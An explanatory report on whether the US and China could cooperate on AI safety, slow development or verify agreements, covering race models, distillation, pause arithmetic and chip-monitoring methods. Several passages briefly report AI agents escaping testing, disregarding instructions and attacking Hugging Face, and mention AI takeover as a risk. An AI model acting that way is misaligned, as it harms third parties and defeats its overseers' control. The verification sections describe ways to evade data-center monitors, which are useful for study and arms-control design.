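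Work with China's civilian nuclear agencies continued, and before the 2008 Olympics the two countries improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes technical projects that Stanford University ran with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020, including work on preventing nuclear terrorism. Experts from both countries met again near Beijing in July 2026, but official cooperation on nuclear security has broken down, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped organize the meeting (NTI, 2026).

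Hecker says security at China's civilian nuclear sites has improved dramatically since his first visit. He doesn't know how much of this improvement reached the military sites, where an accident or theft would be most dangerous, because he and his colleagues lost contact with the people who run them.

The exchanges also show that safety can be hard to separate from capability. In October 1994, Chinese scientists told Hecker's group that they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer. China carried out a test that same week, without telling its guests. According to the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, that test helped China develop more advanced warheads, which later allowed it to put several on one missile. The safety explanation was at least partly true, since China said that the last test in the same series, in July 1996, had proved a less accident-prone explosive.

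### What could rivals share about AI?

American and Chinese researchers already share a good deal by publishing papers together. Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, and that it stayed ahead for the rest of the period they studied. Most American papers on AI safety, however, had no foreign co-authors.

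They consider four ways closer cooperation could go wrong. Joint work might make the world's most advanced AI more powerful, which could be dangerous whoever had it. It might help the rival catch up. It might reveal other secrets, such as weak points in a country's power grid. Or the rival might use its access to do harm, for example by planting a hidden flaw in shared software. They then assess these risks in four areas of research.

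| Area | Example of joint work | Main risks | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Ways to confirm how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors learn about chips or security systems; a partner plants a flaw that lets it fake compliance | Less challenging |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A country shapes the standard to favor its own companies | Less challenging |
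| Infrastructure | A shared computing center for safety research | A partner uses it to build more capable AI, or tampers with it | More challenging |
| Evaluations | Joint tests of what a model can do | A partner learns how to get more out of its own models, or learns secrets about cyberattacks and weapons | More challenging |

The two groups differ mostly in what the partners have to reveal. An inspector may be able to confirm a developer's claim about a training run without learning anything new about the model. The two sides can agree on what counts as an incident without access to each other's systems. But partners who share a test for cyberattacks also give each other a target to train toward.

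Bucknall and colleagues don't rank the areas within each group, and they say that governments should not necessarily avoid the harder two. They also assess only the risks of cooperation, not its benefits. This omission is important because cooperation may help most with evaluations. An agreed definition of an incident will not help Chinese developers much if they don't know how to test whether a model gives help with pathogens.

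Some evaluations are easier to share than others. Two countries could work together on tests for false or biased answers, or on what makes tests reliable in general, without revealing anything about weapons. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which draws on a meeting of scientists from several countries, lists some risk evaluations, verification mechanisms and risk management standards among the areas where competitors can cooperate with little downside.

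Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose sharing far more. They argue that AI's civilian benefits are too large for either country to give it up, but that a race could end in a preventive war. Unlike a missile, a model costs almost nothing to copy, so the leading country could end the race by giving its model to the other. To stop either government from handing over an inferior version, they want both to put their money and best researchers into one joint laboratory. Each country would get its own version of the laboratory's models and roughly half the computing power for running them.

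This would remove the main reason to race, if it worked. But each government would have to believe that the other was not running a better laboratory in secret, and the United States would have to give up a lead that most of its politicians want to extend. Such a laboratory would probably also be fragile, since the nuclear exchanges ended when one country accused the other of theft, even though they involved much less sensitive material.

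### Seatbelts and brakes

Suppose American researchers found a way to make AI systems more reliable and could share it with China without revealing anything else. The United States might still hesitate because, according to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), better "seatbelts and brakes" could allow Chinese organizations to "drive faster and more dangerously." A general who doesn't trust an AI system will keep it away from weapons, but if it becomes somewhat more reliable, he may start to use it before it is reliable enough.

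American officials had a similar worry about Pakistan. They decided not to share PALs with it partly because they feared that a government with better locks would keep its nuclear weapons closer to launch. China makes the same kind of argument about crisis lines, which it says could encourage the United States to act recklessly.

An example with invented figures shows when the worry is justified. Suppose each Chinese AI agent that helps to run a power grid has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a serious accident in a year, and an American technique reduces this to 1 in 400. If China then uses twice as many agents, it will have half as many accidents as before. Accidents will increase only if China uses more than four times as many agents. This comparison is enough only if the accidents stay equally bad. If China responds to the technique by also putting agents in charge of missiles, fewer accidents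 could do more harm.

Fewer accidents also wouldn't address RAND's other concern, that making AI safer often makes it better. One of its examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. Developers can use the technique to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the model more useful, and they can use it to teach loyalty to the Communist Party as easily as anything else. Research into how models work internally has also led, in a few cases, to more efficient designs, which are especially valuable to companies that can't buy enough chips.

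Both concerns face a strong counterargument. An AI accident in China can kill Americans. Chinese researchers are also good enough to find most safety techniques themselves, so if the United States keeps one secret, it may only leave Chinese systems dangerous for longer. RAND accepts much of this, but answers that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up.

RAND prefers talks that cover how to manage AI risks and leave out the technical methods. The two governments could compare the warning signs that would make them stop a project, or explain how they run their safety institutes. The United States might also learn from China, since all three of China's main AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting. Such talks would also help officials get to know each other before they need to cooperate on something urgent. RAND thinks that earlier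 contact made it easier to share PALs with the Soviet Union, and that the lack of it made sharing harder with China and Pakistan.

This is a sensible place to start, but it is probably too cautious as a general rule, because the techniques differ greatly in how much they would help a competitor. A method for detecting that an agent has left its test environment and shutting it down would protect American networks from accidents involving Chinese agents, and would do little to improve Chinese models. A method for making agents dependable over weeks of unsupervised work would be far more useful to China's companies and military, and the United States would have good reason not to share it.

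## If the United States slowed AI development, would China slow down too?

China probably wouldn't choose to slow down while it was behind. It might slow down anyway, because Chinese developers owe much of their progress to American models and would have fewer new ones to learn from. Even an unintended slowdown would affect the size of the American lead, although Americans who ask whether China would follow usually mean a deliberate one.

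### Why racers cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the resulting disaster is equally bad for everyone.

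Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. An American who thinks China winning would be as bad as losing control of AI has an enmity of roughly 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and enmity is 1. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the second team can win by choosing a little less than 0.2. That gives it almost a 20 percent chance of success, which it prefers to letting the leader win. If the leader chooses 0.3, the second team could win only by dropping all precautions, which would make disaster certain. The leader therefore settles on 0.3 and runs a 70 percent risk of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level equals its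 lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.5, the same lead would let it choose 0.6.

This is a formal version of the argument that a large lead gives the United States room to slow down. It also shows that less hostility can have the same effect as a longer lead.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team's capability is a random number between zero and a maximum. The higher the maximum, the more capability matters compared with taking risks. The table shows the chance of disaster under different assumptions about what the teams know, calculated from their formulas with a maximum of 1.5.

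| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Lower enmity between teams reduces the risk in every case, and having fewer teams usually does too. Surprisingly, the teams are safest when none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that doesn't know where it stands chooses a moderate level of safety, but learning that it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, gives it a reason to take more risk.

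The percentages aren't forecasts for the United States and China. The model has one race with one winner, and each team chooses its safety level once and can't respond to what the others do. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller model would allow for different levels of enmity, less precise information and choices made over time. They also leave out teams that would rather have a disaster than see a rival win.

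The model also assumes that precautions always slow development. Parrack (2026) points out in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026. A more careful company might have lost less time.

In 2024, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager modeled rivals who differ in capability and may not know by how much. They found that disclosure gives rivals less reason to take risks if it shows that they are far apart, and more if it shows that they are close. If the model is right, publishing evidence that China has almost caught up could make American developers less careful.

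### When would a rival rather stop?

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* cannot decide against building the AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) considers whether to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. It starts by granting two assumptions behind the case for racing: that whoever builds superintelligence first gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival.

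They argue that if these assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous. If American superintelligence would leave China defenseless, China has a reason to attack American data centers before the project is finished. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. An AI strong enough to defeat a great power's military could also defeat its own makers if they lost control of it. Even if its makers kept control, the few people in charge of it would have enormous power over their own country.

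Katzke and Futerman conclude that the AI race is a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 1 + *p*, so holding back is better when *p* is above one ninth. With these payoffs, a government would need only modest confidence in its rival and could accept imperfect inspections.

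The conclusion depends on the payoffs. Someone who thinks the winner gets everything would value racing alone at more than 10, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman make the fair reply that winning is worth little if the winner first has to survive a war and then keep control of the AI. But that won't persuade a president who considers the danger of losing control a hoax.

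A government that takes the danger seriously could still decide to race. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers those two outcomes equally bad, it will build. It would hold back if it came to believe that China's chance was below 10 percent.

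Their argument covers a narrower measure than a general slowdown. They expect arms control for AI as a whole to fail because civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. They also think the United States can keep a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two companies. Each chooses how fast to develop AI, from a full pause to top speed, and can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate. There is no danger until the better of the two AIs gets ahead of safety research. After that, the further ahead it gets, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both companies' profits.

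When the risk is low, both companies race. When it is high, racing is not an equilibrium, because slowing down is in each company's own interest. At levels in between, racing and slowing down are both equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. Faster progress in safety research favors slowing down, because the companies don't have to wait as long for it to catch up. The model is about companies, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might apply to the United States and China.

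In the pacing equilibrium, the company that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader at some point pauses and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. If the two are level and not too far ahead of safety research, both pause. So even if China kept going at full speed during an American slowdown, it might be willing to pause once it had caught up, but few American politicians would give up the country's lead to test this.

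In this model, secrecy makes pacing harder, since a company that can hide its progress can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. *Racing to the Precipice* finds that ignorance is safest, but it models a single contest in which teams never get a chance to respond to each other, so learning that a rival is close encourages recklessness. The contest between the United States and China is much more like a long one, in which each side can use that knowledge to make its restraint conditional on the other's.

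*Racing to Ruin* (2026) also finds that poor information can prevent a stop that both sides want. When the risk is high relative to profits, each company would prefer to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If they can't observe one another well, they end up in a war of attrition, each holding out and hoping another will quit first.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when self-interest could lead two countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. A column in The New Indian Express, *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, describes the model's four outcomes: both countries pause, both race, both would like to pause but fear being exploited, or the leader pauses while the follower races to overtake it. According to the column, the last outcome ends when the follower comes to fear a catastrophe more, not when it gets fewer chips.

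In all of these later models, whether China would choose to slow down depends heavily on how dangerous its leaders think frontier AI is. Their public statements are mixed. Xi has called for faster measures against loss of control, but Chinese policymakers mostly see the danger as manageable, and prominent experts have rejected a general slowdown.

### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that open-weight models were roughly four to eight months behind closed ones. The gap is similar, but not every open-weight model is Chinese.

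Epoch dates models by their public release, which probably understates the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds two months to allow for this. But ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that by some measures Chinese models are just as capable. The gap varies by task, and China seems to be closest in writing software, the skill that matters most for building the next generation of AI.

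The gap in chips is larger than the gap in models, though estimates of it vary with what they compare.

| Comparison | American advantage in computing power |
|---|---|
| Top American companies and top Chinese companies, including computing power the Chinese rent abroad (Institute for Progress) | About 16 times |
| The two countries (Parrack) | About 9 times |
| One leading American company and one leading Chinese company (Parrack) | About 3.5 times |

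The Institute for Progress calculates that a 16-fold advantage in computing power should produce a lead of about 13 months, based on how past increases in computing power improved models. The observed lead is about half that. The institute attributes the difference to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a more capable one, and estimates that this saves Chinese companies about six and a half months.

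Another possible explanation is that a shortage of chips has taught Chinese engineers to use them more efficiently. ChinaTalk doubts this, because companies with more chips can run more experiments, and because American companies also learn the efficient methods that Chinese companies discover. This argument is reasonable, but the estimate of six and a half months is still rough, since it is based on scarce evidence, including DeepSeek's own distillation experiments.

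### What China takes from American models

Large-scale distillation means sending a model an enormous number of questions and collecting its answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused Chinese companies of doing this through about 16 million exchanges. It said MiniMax was responsible for about 13 million of them and used them mainly to teach its own models to write software. In September, Anthropic described a campaign by Alibaba with 151 million exchanges. Anthropic competes with these companies, but that month the FBI, the National Security Agency and the American cybersecurity agency also accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and said that many AI companies use the technique.

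Following a few months behind has other advantages, and ChinaTalk compares it to riding in another cyclist's slipstream. Chinese companies can copy methods that American companies have already shown to work, and buy specialized training data after the price has dropped. They can learn about promising ideas from published research or from people in the same circles, and spies may steal a model.

The American companies Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to make distillation harder by hiding their models' full reasoning and trying to detect customers who are harvesting answers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the amount of data distillers get by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning has fallen from 54 percent to less than 1 percent.

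Those figures come from the companies, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the defenses. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. A model's skill at writing software is especially hard to protect because customers can see the code it writes and the steps it takes, and can run the code to check that it works.

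If the defenses against distillation hold, the gap between American and Chinese models should start to widen even without a slowdown, and by 2027 it may be clearer how much China depended on distillation. If the gap stays the same, either the defenses have failed or distillation mattered less than the Institute for Progress thinks.

### What a pause would cost

If the leader is *L* months ahead and pauses for *T* months while the follower continues at a fraction *f* of its usual speed, the lead shrinks to *L* − *fT* months, because the follower makes *fT* months of progress during the pause. For example, if the United States is 6 months ahead and pauses for 4 months while China continues at 0.7 of its usual speed, the lead shrinks to 6 − (0.7 × 4) = 3.2 months.

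Amodei wants companies to slow down rather than stop. If the leader keeps moving at a fraction *g* of its usual speed, the lead becomes *L* − (*f* − *g*)*T*. For example, two years at half speed would delay American models by one year. Each case in the table starts with a 6-month lead, and a negative number means China is ahead.

| China's speed (*f*) | Lead after a 4-month pause | Longest pause before China catches up | Lead after two years at half speed |
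|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 months | 6 months | −6 months |
| 0.7 | 3.2 months | 8.6 months | 1.2 months |
| 0.5 | 4 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 0.3 | 4.8 months | 20 months | 10.8 months |

Nobody knows *f*. For a pause of a few months, it doesn't matter much, since the United States keeps some lead in every row. For a delay of a year, whether the United States ends up ahead or behind depends on *f*. Even with the longer starting lead of 9 months that ChinaTalk's adjustment implies, two years at half speed would leave China 3 months ahead if it didn't slow down at all.

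The estimate that China would be 13 months behind without distillation doesn't give a value for *f*, because it describes where China would be if it had never learned from American models, not how fast it would move after new ones stopped coming. A Chinese company 7 months behind would start the pause with 7 months of American releases that it hadn't yet matched. It could keep learning from those for a while, so *f* would probably be close to 1 at first and fall later. A short pause might therefore shrink the American lead by nearly the full length of the pause, while a long one would shrink it by less per month.

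*f* also depends on what the United States does. If American companies keep releasing better models at half the usual pace, Chinese companies have more to copy than they would during a full pause, which makes the bottom rows of the last column unlikely. Tighter controls on chips and distillation would lower *f*. China could raise it by spending more or by pooling several companies' chips in one national project.

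The formula also fails once the follower catches up. If China took the lead, it would have nobody to copy and would have to find the next methods itself.

In the first of the two American slowdowns that ChinaTalk compares, the government limits how much computing power companies may use for research, or how far they may use AI to automate it. Even a large cut in computing power would cause a fairly short delay, because each further step in capability takes many times more computing power than the last. If a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months, as the Institute for Progress calculates, each of the four doublings is worth a little over 3 months, so giving up half of American computing power would shorten the lead by about 3 months. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it.

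In the other kind of slowdown, American companies keep building models but wait longer to release them. The United States gives up even less this way, because Chinese companies lose access to new models while American research continues. If a developer delays each release by six months, its Chinese followers wait six months longer for something to copy. The real gap between the two countries might even widen. But as ChinaTalk acknowledges, delaying releases doesn't slow the growth of AI capabilities. It would give the company more time to find out whether a model helped people make pathogens, but it wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which came from agents that OpenAI was still testing.

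Parrack also thinks the United States could slow down without falling behind. He estimates that a leading American company, with 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese rival, could do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. On those figures, it could cut its research speed almost in half and still keep up. The United States could also run about nine times as many AI workers and defenders as China, even if the two countries' models were equally good.

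Parrack considers several objections, including the possibility that China pools its chips while American companies can't. This is a serious problem for his estimate, because four Chinese companies working together would have more computing power than one American company with 3.5 times as much as each of them. Antitrust law might stop American companies from pooling their chips unless the government helped. Parrack also says that China could erase much or all of the American lead overnight by stealing models or research secrets, since American companies are not on track to protect them from a foreign state. He sees this as a reason for pacing, which would give the companies time to improve their security.

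### How Americans disagree about slowing down

Trump thinks China would use an American slowdown to win. He called the campaign for one a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the United States, The Korea Times reports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter." Leavy (2026) agrees with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

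If Trump and Bessent are right about what the winner gets, even a small chance of losing the lead is a strong argument against slowing down. But an agreement would also be harder to reach. The New Indian Express reports that in Roussel and colleagues' model, a bigger prize for the winner leaves fewer situations in which any agreement is rational. Chinese leaders who believed that the winner takes everything would also have a strong reason to race.

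In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants to slow down without giving up the lead. He says two things changed his mind. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since roughly the summer of 2026, because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The second is that the agents in the Hugging Face attack behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective." He thinks more capable agents with the same disregard for instructions could have caused a catastrophe.

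When others called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because the AI models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now says that researchers could learn a great deal from existing models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His view answers one of the better arguments for racing, which is that slowing down AI also slows down safety research if researchers need advanced models to study. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out this argument but reject its conclusion. Amodei may be right that researchers already have more than enough to study, though the last methods needed to control a much stronger AI could still depend on having one.

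His plan would place outside evaluators inside each company, set common limits on how fast companies in democratic countries advance AI, and seek coordination with authoritarian governments. The companies would need government help to agree on limits, and he doesn't insist that the steps come strictly in that order.

TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that Amodei wants to keep the lead of democracies over autocracies "as large as possible" so that they have room to slow down. He would withhold advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stop smuggling, and close off Chinese access to foreign data centers. He also wants stronger protection against model theft and distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. In terms of the formula, he wants to increase *L* and reduce *f*, then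 use part of the lead for safety.

He describes four levels of global coordination, rising from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. He calls agreement on a full pause "unlikely." The third level is a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The New Indian Express objects that a satellite can count missiles, but nobody can yet measure from outside how fast an AI is improving itself.

Amodei's plan is coherent, but its extra year or two would be hard to fit within the American lead over China. A lead of six or nine months is enough for a short delay. The United States could delay for a full year and stay ahead only if China also slowed down considerably, either by agreement or because it ran short of chips and of models to copy. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed principles for American legislation, which could bind American companies but not Chinese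 ones.

A July 2026 open letter, which circulated among employees of AI companies, asked Washington to back international work on the tools that pacing AI development would require. According to Fudenberg and Koh, more than 1,300 computer scientists signed it. Washington could agree without slowing anything down, or even deciding whether it ever would. The United States would lose little if China refused to take part, and the work might make a later agreement possible.

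Some critics of pacing object for a different reason than Trump does, warning that government limits would mainly protect established companies from new competitors. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei never shows why a Chinese lead would be so dangerous. A small advantage in models may not bring military domination, because manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. Bauschard also asks how China would react if the United States got the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants for it.

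Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject racing altogether and argue that it makes several catastrophes more likely, including a preventive war and a takeover by AI systems that pursue their own goals. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so someone who doubts one still has reason to consider the others. If they are right that a country can influence whether its rival races, a forecast that China would never slow down depends partly on what the United States is expected to do.

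### Beijing's reply

China's government responded to Amodei's essay within two days. When asked about it on September 14, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, and that all parties should work together, ABC News reports. He did not directly say whether China would slow down.

*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry took Amodei's essay as more evidence that the United States wants "technological hegemony in AI." The ministry treated a company executive's blog post as American policy, although the American president had just attacked the same proposal.

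The state-run Global Times, which had already called the essay a Cold War playbook, published the views of three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, said that Amodei admitted he would need China's cooperation while trying to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who works on AI for robots in Shenzhen, said that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilization, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure."

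These replies are mostly about the chip restrictions and Anthropic's motives. They barely address whether frontier AI is advancing too fast, so they don't show how Beijing would respond to a slowdown that applied equally to both countries and came without new restrictions. Nobody in the American government has offered such a slowdown. The foreign ministry could have said that China would consider slowing down if the United States did, which would have embarrassed Trump without China giving anything up. That it didn't say this is weak evidence that Beijing didn't want to raise the possibility.

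Chip controls and barriers to distillation slow China's AI development, which makes it safer for the United States to slow down alone. But they also convince Beijing that a slowdown is a plan to keep China behind, which makes an agreement less likely. The United States doesn't need an agreement for a delay of a few months, so these measures are probably worthwhile in that case. During a delay of a year or two, however, the United States might use up its lead and then need China's consent, after the measures had given Beijing reasons to refuse.

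Evidence about accidents might do more to persuade Chinese leaders. If they are underestimating the danger, detailed reports of how American AI agents escaped and what they did could correct that without much reducing the American lead. According to The New Indian Express, Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing such data with Beijing. Chinese leaders may be more likely to believe reports about Chinese models, though. Huawei's chairman has suggested that those models may have to improve before their developers feel the risks.

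## Could each side check that the other was complying?

An agreement needs more checking when a country could gain more by cheating. If the United States and China agreed to slow AI development for a year or more, each would want proof that the other was slowing down. Many other safety measures need far less proof. For example, a country that tests its models to learn what they can do gains little by faking the results, so its rival hardly needs to check.

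| Kind of measure | What a country could gain by cheating | What its rival would have to check | Checking needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and risk management | Faster releases | That each test took place, on the real model | Almost none if each country wants the results; some if it tests only as part of a bargain |
| Incident reporting | Less embarrassment | That companies aren't hiding accidents | Some, though a foreign victim may notice an accident anyway |
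| Keeping dangerous capabilities from non-state actors | Customers and goodwill abroad | That models refuse dangerous requests | Little for public models, which anyone can test |
| Human control of weapons | Faster weapons | Software and procedures inside secret military systems | A great deal, except where each country wants the rule for itself |
| Limits on the pace of development | A lead in the most capable AI | What every large group of AI chips is doing | A great deal |

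It is also easier for a developer to prove that it ran a safety test than that it hasn't trained a forbidden model. It can show inspectors the test, but to rule out forbidden training, it has to account for all its chips, and its government has to show that nobody is hiding others. Human control of weapons may be even harder to check, because a military could change a drone's software as soon as the inspectors left. Most methods that researchers have proposed monitor chips in data centers, so they would reveal little about weapons.

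### What inspectors would have to find out

The chips that train frontier models are much easier to count than copies of a program. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a system built around chips. Developers and governments would declare the chips they had, and inspectors would then have to answer four questions.

1. Did the developer produce its models in the way it declared?
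2. Do those models follow the rules, for example by passing the required tests?
3. Did the declared data centers do any other large-scale work?
4. Is anyone hiding a data center or a large group of chips?

A cheating government would look for the question that inspectors were worst at answering, so the system is only about as strong as its weakest part. Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of checks, three that use technology and three that rely on people. Inspectors could in principle use any one layer to answer all four questions, so if one layer failed, they might still catch the cheating with another.

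In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged that most of the methods they studied needed years of research before they could be used. But they argued that physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors who can enter a data center could count its chips and install cameras right away, without waiting for chips whose reported location can be trusted.

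### Records and limits inside the chip

The first layer uses security features built into AI chips. One, secure boot, lets a chip start only with approved software. That software could keep a signed record of the code and data the chip used, and the record would expose a developer that trained a larger model than it declared. Another, confidential computing, could let a rival test a model without seeing its parameters. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic.

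Chips could also be designed to limit what their owners do, for example by shutting down unless they regularly receive a new license. Scher and Thiergart see particular promise in a simpler limit on the connections between chips. Inspectors might let 128 chips exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with anything else. The group could still answer users' questions, which requires moving little data in or out, but it couldn't usefully join thousands of other chips in a large training run. The limit would require only minor changes to existing technology, though inspectors would have to check that nobody had added faster cables.

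Signed records are further from being ready, because a government could break a chip's security and forge them. Hardware makers have a mixed record of preventing such attacks. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips would cost $120 billion. China would also have to trust an American company's chips, and the United States would have to trust Huawei's.

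### Devices attached to the data center

The second layer, network taps, could avoid some of these problems because the taps are separate equipment attached to ordinary chips. They record the data that chips exchange. Inspectors would choose random samples, re-run the declared work on computers that both sides had secured, and check whether the results matched. A mismatch would suggest a false declaration or hidden work. However, a cheater might hide messages in ordinary-looking traffic, and the most thorough taps would require companies to redesign the hardware that connects their chips.

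*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a tap on every cable between a data center and the outside world. The device would send inspectors only hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the data. The developer would keep the data and produce it when challenged, and could see every hash that left the building to make sure that inspectors weren't extracting its secrets.

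If the developer had falsified one record in a thousand, inspectors making 3,200 random challenges would have about a 96 percent chance of catching at least one false record. The chance that every challenge would miss is 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 4 percent.

The device is only a design, but Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. The device would make it hard to send the results of a secret training run out of the building, but it would not prevent the run itself. Guards would still have to stop people from carrying the results out on a disk.

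The third layer uses sensors that measure physical signals such as power use. Inspectors would compare the readings with what the declared work should have needed, a method called compute accounting. If a site's chips could do 100 days of work and the declared jobs needed only 60, the developer would have to explain the other 40.

Power readings alone leave a lot of room for cheating, because a developer can do its declared work with less energy than inspectors expect and use the energy saved for hidden work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured this on Nvidia's A100 chips and found that a cheater could hide work equal to at least 41 percent of a machine's capacity. In the paper's worst case the limit was 116 percent, which is possible because hidden work can use a faster number format than declared work. The figure fell to 5.9 percent when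 inspectors could also re-run the declared work and impose strict conditions on the operator.

Sensors can also help identify what kind of work a chip is doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes two earlier studies from the same year. Gargiulo and Kulp distinguished training from other work with 97 percent accuracy by measuring a chip's electric current, and Rahman and Tajdari reached 98 percent with readings from nine types of chip. Detection fell below 50 percent for some disguises the detectors had not learned to recognize, although Gargiulo and Kulp raised their detection rate back to at least 98 percent with a second test.

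In a laboratory test published in November 2026, Kimpson tried the opposite approach, training a monitor to recognize permitted work and flag everything else. Using an electrical current probe on one Nvidia H200, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

This result is encouraging, but it comes from one chip running a small model, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise to beat the monitor. At the same rate of false alarms, a data center that monitored 26,000 chips separately would have about 3,000 false alarms an hour. The method also depends on recordings that contain only permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 five-second segments of training to the 340 segments that set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training and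 raised no extra alarms that would have warned the inspectors. A government that knew when inspectors were making their recordings could try to contaminate them in the same way.

### Staff and spies

The other three layers are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Large AI projects involve many people who might reveal a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. An agreement could let employees see what their company had declared, meet inspectors in private, and earn a reward for reporting a lie. Interviews might catch people whose accounts don't match. Spies can look for hidden sites without the other government's permission, but their own government often can't publish the evidence. Other countries may then not believe its accusations, as the dispute over China's alleged nuclear test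 shows.

Governments could use these methods soon because the methods need little new technology, but it is much less clear how well they would work. A government could give secret work to a small, closely watched team, and that team could get smaller still as AI does more of the research. A Chinese engineer who talked to American inspectors might be prosecuted as a spy. The Soviet biological weapons program stayed largely secret for years despite its huge staff.

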